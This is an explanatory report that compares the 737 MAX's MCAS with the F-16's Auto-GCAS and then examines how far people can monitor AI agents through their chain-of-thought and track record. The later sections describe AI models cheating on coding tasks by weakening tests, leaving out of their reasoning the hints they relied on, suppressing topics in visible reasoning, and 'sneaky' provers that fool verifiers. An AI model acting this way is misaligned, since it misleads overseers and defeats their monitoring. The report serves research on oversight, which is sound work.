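The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they would probably change how the airplane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too great, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the airplane approaches a stall. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, explains that MCAS solved this problem by tilting the nose down. It also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

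MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. They normally use electric switches on the control wheel, but they can also turn a large trim wheel by hand. MCAS used the same electric motor as the switches. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack was high.

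### One sensor and repeated commands

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but on any one flight MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose down by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. A full activation therefore lasted just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches, but doing so also reset the system. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

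A pilot who trimmed only briefly after each activation ended up further nose down each time. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations could reach the limit. By then, pulling on the column might not keep the airplane level. On other 737s, pulling the column back stops any electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this familiar safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling.

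Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. In that time, MCAS would move the stabilizer only 0.81 degrees. Boeing's simulator tests covered an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit in the original design, but not the later limit of 2.5 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", a category that did not require a detailed analysis of single failures.

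Pilots had little chance of learning any of this. In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that the system worked in the background, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it, and that existing procedures would cover any fault.

Boeing had also intended every MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed. By mistake, the software showed the alert only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

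### Lion Air flight 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, installed a replacement sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. Lion Air had not chosen the optional display, so no alert appeared.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake during takeoff, a warning that the airplane was about to stall. MCAS then activated 12 times. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit, pointed out that the airplane was diving. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain turned off the stabilizer's motor with a pair of cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. His entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches.

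The same airplane took off the next morning as flight 610. The captain kept control for a while with long electric trim inputs, but he handed over to the first officer without telling him that these were necessary. One activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, where lower numbers mean more nose down, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. The force needed on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. All 189 people on board died.

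Either cutout switch would have stopped MCAS, and the pilots' checklist for a "runaway" stabilizer included using the switches. But a typical runaway is continuous, and MCAS paused whenever the pilots trimmed. They could also have mistaken it for the 737's existing Speed Trim System, which routinely moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. The shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, and warnings about airspeed and altitude led them to a different checklist.

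KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the missing guidance and alert, poor maintenance records, and the crew's handling and communication. The investigators thought the earlier crew had benefited from discussing the airplane's problems with the engineer before takeoff. The third pilot may have helped as much. Neither crew had been told about MCAS, so the earlier flight shows that pilots could stop the system without understanding it, though it could take them nearly four minutes.

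### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots to use the runaway stabilizer checklist for this fault. On March 10, 2019, only 13 seconds after the second MCAS activation on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, according to the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The captain agreed. MCAS soon issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move.

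The switches had worked, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim while the airplane was still badly out of trim. Just over a minute later, the first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it was not working. The airplane was now flying fast enough to set off the overspeed warning, and air pushes harder on the stabilizer at higher speeds, which makes the wheel harder to turn. In the last half minute, MCAS moved the stabilizer once more, so the crew had presumably switched the motor back on. All 157 people on board died. A stop control for an AI agent would have a similar flaw if it also disabled the tools people needed to undo the agent's work.

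Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash. Ethiopia's bureau gave a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and its "unrecoverable" activation system. The NTSB objected that the crew's management of the emergency should also count as a cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. France's accident investigators raised similar concerns, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. They said that the pilots had not discussed or diagnosed the problem before MCAS activated, and that by leaving the engine power high they had let the airplane reach a speed at which it was extremely difficult to control by hand. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation thought the pilots'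 performance had played a greater role than the design.

The transcript supports part of this criticism. The pilots mentioned the speed several times but never talked about reducing power, and the captain tried to engage the autopilot while the column was shaking. But the critics' account is also evidence against the design. The surest way to stop MCAS left the pilots with a wheel they could turn only if they had already controlled their speed, which they had to do while several warnings were going off at once.

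### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air investigation, Boeing announced three changes to MCAS, along with new manuals and training. Boeing also corrected the missing alert.

| Change | Original design | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates only if both sensors agree | It relied on one sensor | Predictability, because one bad sensor no longer triggers it |
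| It activates only once in response to a false reading | It could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Directability, because the pilot's correction lasts |
| The pilot can always overcome its maximum movement with the column | Repeated movements could add up to more than the column could counter | Directability |
| The sensor alert works on every airplane | It required an optional display | Observability |
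| Manuals and training cover what pilots need to know | They left MCAS out | Predictability |

With the limit on movement, pilots can counter an unwanted activation with the column alone, as Boeing's safety analysis originally assumed. That assumption was reasonable for one movement of 0.6 degrees but not for several movements of 2.5 degrees.

Comparing the sensors probably does the most to prevent another such crash. The two sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have kept MCAS off both times. But pilots also lose the help of MCAS near a stall whenever the sensors disagree. Boeing evidently decided that this was safer than letting MCAS act on bad data.

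### How Auto-GCAS decides when to act

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working airplane into the ground because they lose their sense of which way is up or pass out during a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier systems gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on.

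Auto-GCAS locates the airplane on a digital map of terrain heights and continually calculates the path the airplane would follow if it began to recover at that moment. When that path would only just clear the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the airplane is safe.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the designers' three priorities. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the airplane, then avoid impeding the mission, and only then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low or dive toward the ground on purpose. Pilots can switch the system off, and one that pulled up whenever the ground was close would be useless to them.

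To find out how long the system should wait before pulling up, the developers had test pilots fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these flights, the developers worked out the moment after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that moment and the last moment at which a pull-up would still clear the ground.

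Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the height an airplane needs to recover depends heavily on how it is flying. An F-16 diving at a steady 390 knots uses about 440 feet of height in a 5-G pull-up from a 30-degree dive and almost 1,600 feet from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright and building up force. A system set to act at 1,600 feet would interrupt the shallower dive about three and a half seconds too early. Defining a nuisance by the time left before the last possible recovery avoids this problem.

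As the airplane approaches that point, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other, and the system acts at about the moment they meet. The chevrons make the system's state observable and its next action predictable. The pull-up is the one pilots learn in training. Defence Blog notes that the pilot doesn't need to do anything for the system to work but can override it.

### Its record and pilots' trust

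Auto-GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. In an undated count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can stop 98 percent of the crashes it was designed to prevent.

The laboratory helped develop Auto-GCAS, and any count of lives saved depends on judging what would have happened without the system. In some cases there is little doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training maneuver, after which the system rolled the airplane upright. The count leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't show how often Auto-GCAS makes the right decision in service.

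Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it did not give false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar maneuver. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers' side of the program and attributed its success partly to how well the engineers and test pilots understood each other's priorities.

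These pilots had seen the system work many times, and some of the researchers came from the organizations that developed or tested it. Lyons and colleagues also warn of too much trust. A pilot who expects to be rescued may fly more aggressively, and the chevrons could make this worse by showing exactly how much room is left. Observability could then increase the risk that the system was built to reduce. Interviews with operational pilots, such as those in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), are better suited to detecting a shift toward more aggressive flying, because these pilots use the system on ordinary missions.

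### What acting late costs

Auto-GCAS gives up some protection by acting late. In the 30-degree dive described above, the airplane loses about 330 feet a second. Any error in the terrain map, the airplane's estimated position or the predicted pull-up has to fit within the nuisance budget. An earlier trigger would leave more room for such errors and might prevent a few more crashes.

But it would protect nobody while it was switched off. Suppose an earlier trigger could prevent every crash of this kind, but annoyed pilots so much that they turned the system off on one flight in ten. If crashes were equally likely on all flights, it would prevent 90 percent of them, fewer than a later trigger that could prevent 98 percent and that pilots always left on. The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows why the designers could rank collision avoidance third and still save more lives.

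The late trigger also makes the system easier to predict, because pilots can assume that it will not intervene during any maneuver they would normally consider safe. Pilots could not assume this of MCAS after a sensor failure, because it could activate in ordinary flight and work against what they were deliberately doing.

### Whether autonomous systems need the three requirements

MCAS clearly needed observability, predictability and directability, because its safety depended on pilots correcting its mistakes. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would notice an unwanted movement, recognize what to do and reverse the movement in time. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, MCAS had a hard dependency on the pilots whenever its sensor failed, but Boeing had not given them what they needed to correct the system.

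Auto-GCAS is a less straightforward example because the unconscious pilots it saves cannot see the chevrons, foresee the pull-up or override it. The requirements matter on all the other flights, when a conscious pilot has to decide whether to leave the system on. They also matter if the system is about to pull up by mistake.

Auto-GCAS met the three requirements and MCAS did not, but this may not fully explain why one succeeded and the other failed, because the systems also differed greatly in reliability. A second sensor would probably have kept MCAS from activating on either flight, even if pilots had still known nothing about it, and false alarms mattered more to the test pilots than the chevrons did. The Speed Trim System also moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command, and 737 pilots usually have no reason to redirect it. A reliable system that makes small adjustments may need much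 less observability and directability than one that can put an airplane into a dive.

The Ethiopian crash provides more specific evidence than the comparison between the two systems. The crew had a published procedure and used the cutout switches quickly, but could not then restore the trim by hand. Knowing how to stop the system was not enough, because stopping it left them without a practical way to recover. Researchers could test how much each requirement contributes by giving pilots in a simulator the same false activation, with and without an alert, and with and without a cutout that preserves their own electric trim.

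## Reading an AI agent's reasoning to learn its intent

Two chevrons are enough to show an F-16 pilot when Auto-GCAS is about to pull up, because the system does only one thing. An AI agent can run commands, edit files and send messages, so no gauge could show what it will do next. Its chain of thought, the text a language model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, is the closest thing to a view of its intent. If an agent is about to weaken a failing software test instead of repairing the program, its chain of thought may contain that plan before the agent edits the test.

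Whether people can rely on this text depends on whether it is readable (a person can follow it), faithful (it includes whatever actually drove the behavior) and monitorable (a reader can use it to foresee or catch an action). Text can have one of these qualities and lack another. A clear paragraph about the program's fault is unfaithful if the model really took its answer from a comment in the file. Reasoning that gives a false motive for editing the test is still useful to a monitor if it shows that the edit is coming.

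### Why reasoning text may show intent

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for reading this text. Its many authors came from independent research groups and competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Dragan, had earlier worked out the legibility formula for robot motion.

They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative, the first being that models need it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which run through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a piece of text. Within one pass, information moves only upward through the stack. To carry out more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and a sufficiently long plan must pass through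 it. Because models learn from human writing, they usually use words there in their ordinary sense.

The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning by habit, even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because further training can change a habit more easily than it can change the number of layers.

A model's reasoning is also more likely to reveal its intent because developers mostly reward the final answer and not the reasoning, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. In tests, models that cheated or followed a malicious instruction on a website have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so.

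A model's written reasoning does affect its answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning that steered them away from an answer they would normally have listed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had included that answer almost every time, but after the insertion it did so in roughly 10 to 40 percent of cases. Still, written reasoning can influence an answer and leave out other things that influenced it.

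### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data.

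As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of completeness. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement soon leveled off.

Those models are now old. Young ran a similar experiment with 498 questions on 12 newer or comparable models that their developers had released for anyone to run. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. By the stricter of two measures, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation.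 QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56 and 81 percent.

| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, by keyword search backed by three AI judges | Acknowledged, by one stricter AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 69% | 36% |
| A professor's opinion | 97% | 54% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 60% | 70% |
| The answer an automatic grader expected | 81% | 78% |
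| An answer obtained without authorization | 88% | 79% |

The two measures differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the stricter judge counted only reasoning that depended on it. Models evidently often mentioned the opinion and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. A person who skimmed such reasoning would see the hint but might not realize that it had determined the answer.

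The choice of measure also makes it hard to say how much models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's experiment, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 88 percent of the time, but in their answers only 29 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, although answers to multiple-choice questions are often too short to discuss what influenced them.

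Asking a model afterwards what it saw can reveal information that its reasoning left out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models acknowledged between 36 and 72 percent of hints in their reasoning, depending on the kind of hint. When the researchers asked the models whether they had seen the hint, they said yes about 90 percent of the time for every kind. However, it is easier to admit seeing a hint than to admit relying on it.

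*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning can be unfaithful on ordinary questions too, without planted hints. For example, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Measuring what a monitor can learn

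Guan and colleagues at OpenAI took a more practical approach in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They asked whether a monitor, usually a second language model, could predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, describe the three kinds of property they tested:

- Influence: whether something in the prompt, such as a hint, affected the answer.
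- Process: which steps the model took, for example whether it applied a certain theorem.
- Outcome: what the result was like, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task.

In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer. For outcomes, its score is the geometric mean of the share of bad cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 90 percent of cheating but clears only 40 percent of honest work scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 percent.

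Influence is harder to score because nobody can directly see which answers a hint caused. Suppose a model chooses an option 20 percent of the time without a hint and 80 percent of the time with one. The hint must then have caused at least 60 of every 80 choices of that option made with the hint, or 75 percent. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in only 30 percent of those 80 choices, it scores 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4 out of 1. The method scores many answers together but cannot identify which ones the hint caused.

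Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that model size affected monitorability through its effect on reasoning length. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation overall. They called this extra computation the monitorability tax.

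*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. An AI judge rated how complete and clear the reasoning was from 0 to 4, and the average on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The researchers then rewarded the model when the reasoning in one attempt at a question made that attempt's output easier to predict than the model's other attempts did. This reversed 56 percent of the drop in the rating, but also about a fifth of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it reversed only 24 percent of the drop and more than a quarter of the reduction in length.

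The same training helped with a model whose reasoning no longer revealed when it cheated in its code. A monitor went from catching 1.4 percent of the cheating to catching 37 percent, with false alarms on 4 percent of honest solutions, but it still missed most of the cheating.

Bürger and colleagues found a gap in the argument that hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. They chose medical diagnoses that models almost never got right without writing out their reasoning, then checked which facts about the patient affected the answer. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses, and the reasoning almost never acknowledged it. A model may need several written steps to interpret laboratory results, yet take the patient's sex into account in a single step that it doesn't write down. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when what the monitor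 is looking for itself takes many consecutive steps.

If they are right, someone reading an agent's reasoning is more likely to see an elaborate plan than a quick bias. This would be somewhat reassuring about sabotage, which usually takes planning. It would be less reassuring about an agent that deletes the wrong folder, since Korbak and colleagues point out that some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

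### Newer models and developers' policies

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at shaping their reasoning when instructed to, which made it more trustworthy as evidence of their intent. By the end of the year, researchers at OpenAI and in the British government were describing a decline in that trustworthiness.

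The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. For example, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

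The 40-minute figure weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons, because a model that can work out more without writing has to write out its plan on fewer tasks. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and co-authors at OpenAI traced the change partly to better basic training and some architectural changes. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

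Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. In September 2026, safety researchers said that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had signed that paper.

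Pachocki and co-authors call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They note that monitorability can also come from a model's actions or internal activity, but that OpenAI has so far relied on chains of thought as well. The company therefore expects one of its safeguards to weaken.

Users may not get to see an agent's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should show it to them. Users who see it could spot and report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less faithful. A person working with an agent might therefore have less evidence of its intent than the developer who monitors it.

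### The price of solutions that people can check

Developers can instead train a model to write for its readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics problems to measure how much accuracy a model loses when trained this way. They call a solution legible if a reader can check it and spot any errors, whereas robot motion is called legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from it.

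In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

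The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its basic training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did.

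The verifier was then trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it less likely to miss the same errors again. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more correctly. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions.

But the prover's accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of about 60 percent for the checkable solutions and 80 percent for those from training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

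They also suspected that their figure was too high, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that it would be easier to check. Accuracy was 57.0 percent for the solver and 56.9 percent after translation, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the original method. Their models were small and several years old, and they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Still, the loss of accuracy seems largely avoidable if a developer is willing to run a second model.

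A translator suits mathematics because a proof is valid if every step is valid, however its author found it. It is less suited to revealing intent because it writes after the solver has finished, so its text may justify the answer well but be unrelated to how the solver reached it. Someone who wants to know why an agent edited a test, and whether it will edit another, needs the original reasoning.

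### Whether a fluent account informs its reader

Mirsky and colleagues object more broadly that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without revealing what it is based on, and that explanations do not consistently help people and AI systems perform better together. If so, giving people more reasoning could increase their trust without informing them better. Someone who has to approve a plan faces the same problem when the plan is plausible but wrong.

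The prover-verifier study provides some support. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. People did not become significantly better at judging this prover's solutions, and they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. Both results come from a pilot study in which ten people saw the solutions in the order of training, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. In the main experiment, people's judgments improved when the training also exposed the verifier to convincing errors, which shows that the problem is not inevitable.

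How much a reader gains from an agent's reasoning also depends on the reader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had one model defend its answers to 513 very hard questions while another model, the checker, challenged them. When the models came from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, the checker accepted 74 percent of true initial answers unchanged and 37 percent of false ones. With Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku, it accepted 25 percent of the true answers and 32 percent of the false ones. The higher rate for false answers may be due to chance, but the checker in the Anthropic pair clearly got little help from the arguments. It may have lacked the knowledge to challenge them.

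The objection is strongest when an agent's account is used as a reason to trust the agent. It is weaker when the account is used to look for trouble, because incomplete evidence can still help. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can help a monitor even when it does not faithfully explain the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which monitors that read the reasoning caught more misbehavior than monitors that saw only actions. They add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the agent can easily be made to try again.

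A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two uses differ. Suppose one in every 100 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor reading the agent's reasoning flags 60 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 60 harmful and 99 harmless ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that an action is harmful from 1 percent to 38 percent, which is a strong reason to stop and look. Of the 9,841 actions it does not flag, 40 are harmful, so the absence of a flag only lowers the chance from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

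These numbers are based on the assumption that the reasoning is equally revealing in every case. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. If the worst actions come with the most innocent reasoning, the absence of a flag is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A person who skips checking an action because the reasoning looked fine could then be worse off than one who never read the reasoning.

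## How repeatable and forecastable AI agents are

People who cannot read an agent's reasoning, or do not trust it, can still judge the agent by its record. If a customer-service agent has handled hundreds of refunds correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly. But an average success rate does not show whether the agent would succeed twice at the same task, or whether people could predict which tasks it will get wrong.

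Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how repeatable and forecastable 15 models were as agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026, and reliability improved much less than accuracy. One of the two tests, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent changes airline bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Errors such as wrong answer keys affected 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results cover the other 26.

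The researchers ran each task several times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the developer's servers. They calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

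### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each complete 80 percent of their tasks. The erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, every time it tries. The steady agent always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them by outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

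Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The erratic agent has a p of 0.8 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, on each. The steady agent scores 1 on each task because it either always succeeds or always fails at it.

A user who has learned which tasks the steady agent fails can do those themselves and delegate the rest. The user can't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, but retrying helps. Over five attempts at a task, it has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though only a 33 percent chance of succeeding every time. Retrying is useful only if someone can recognize a failure and undo it, which may be easy when a software test fails but hard when a refund has already gone to the wrong customer.

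Testing an agent only a few times per task makes it look steadier than it is, because a few successes in a row may be luck. The erratic agent's average score would rise from 0.36 to 0.49 with five attempts per task, and to 0.57 with three. The researchers also corrected an earlier version of the formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so their first published figures made agents look less consistent than they were.

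### The route to the result

An agent can reach the same result through different steps, which matters to anyone who has to review its work or fit their own around it. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs of a task in two ways. Distributional consistency measures how similar the mix of actions is. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Sequence consistency measures how similar the order of actions is. To calculate it, they divide each pair's edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) by the length of the longer sequence, average the results, and subtract that average from 1.

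For example, a coding agent might read a file, edit it and then run a test on one attempt, but on the next read the file and run the test before editing. Both attempts have the same mix of actions, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so sequence consistency is only 0.33.

All 15 models scored higher for the mix of actions than for their order. Averaged over both tests, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Someone who works with such an agent can roughly foresee which kinds of actions it will take, but not their order.

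### Confidence that matches success

A steady agent is convenient only if the user can tell which tasks it will fail. The researchers therefore asked each agent, after each task, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They call an agent predictable if these ratings match its success, and they measure the match in two main ways.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. The researchers sort the tasks into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1:

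calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

If an agent is 90 percent confident about every task and succeeds at 80 percent, the gap is 0.1 and its calibration is 0.9.

Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its ratings which fifth of the work to check. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The researchers subtract it from 1, so higher scores are better.

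All these ratings come after the agent has acted, when the refund may already have gone out. Even excellent scores would help a user decide which work to check, but not which tasks to delegate.

### Results by model

The table's figures for the airline test come from four Princeton sources: the *Provider* page for Google, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

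| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Same mix of actions | Same order of actions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
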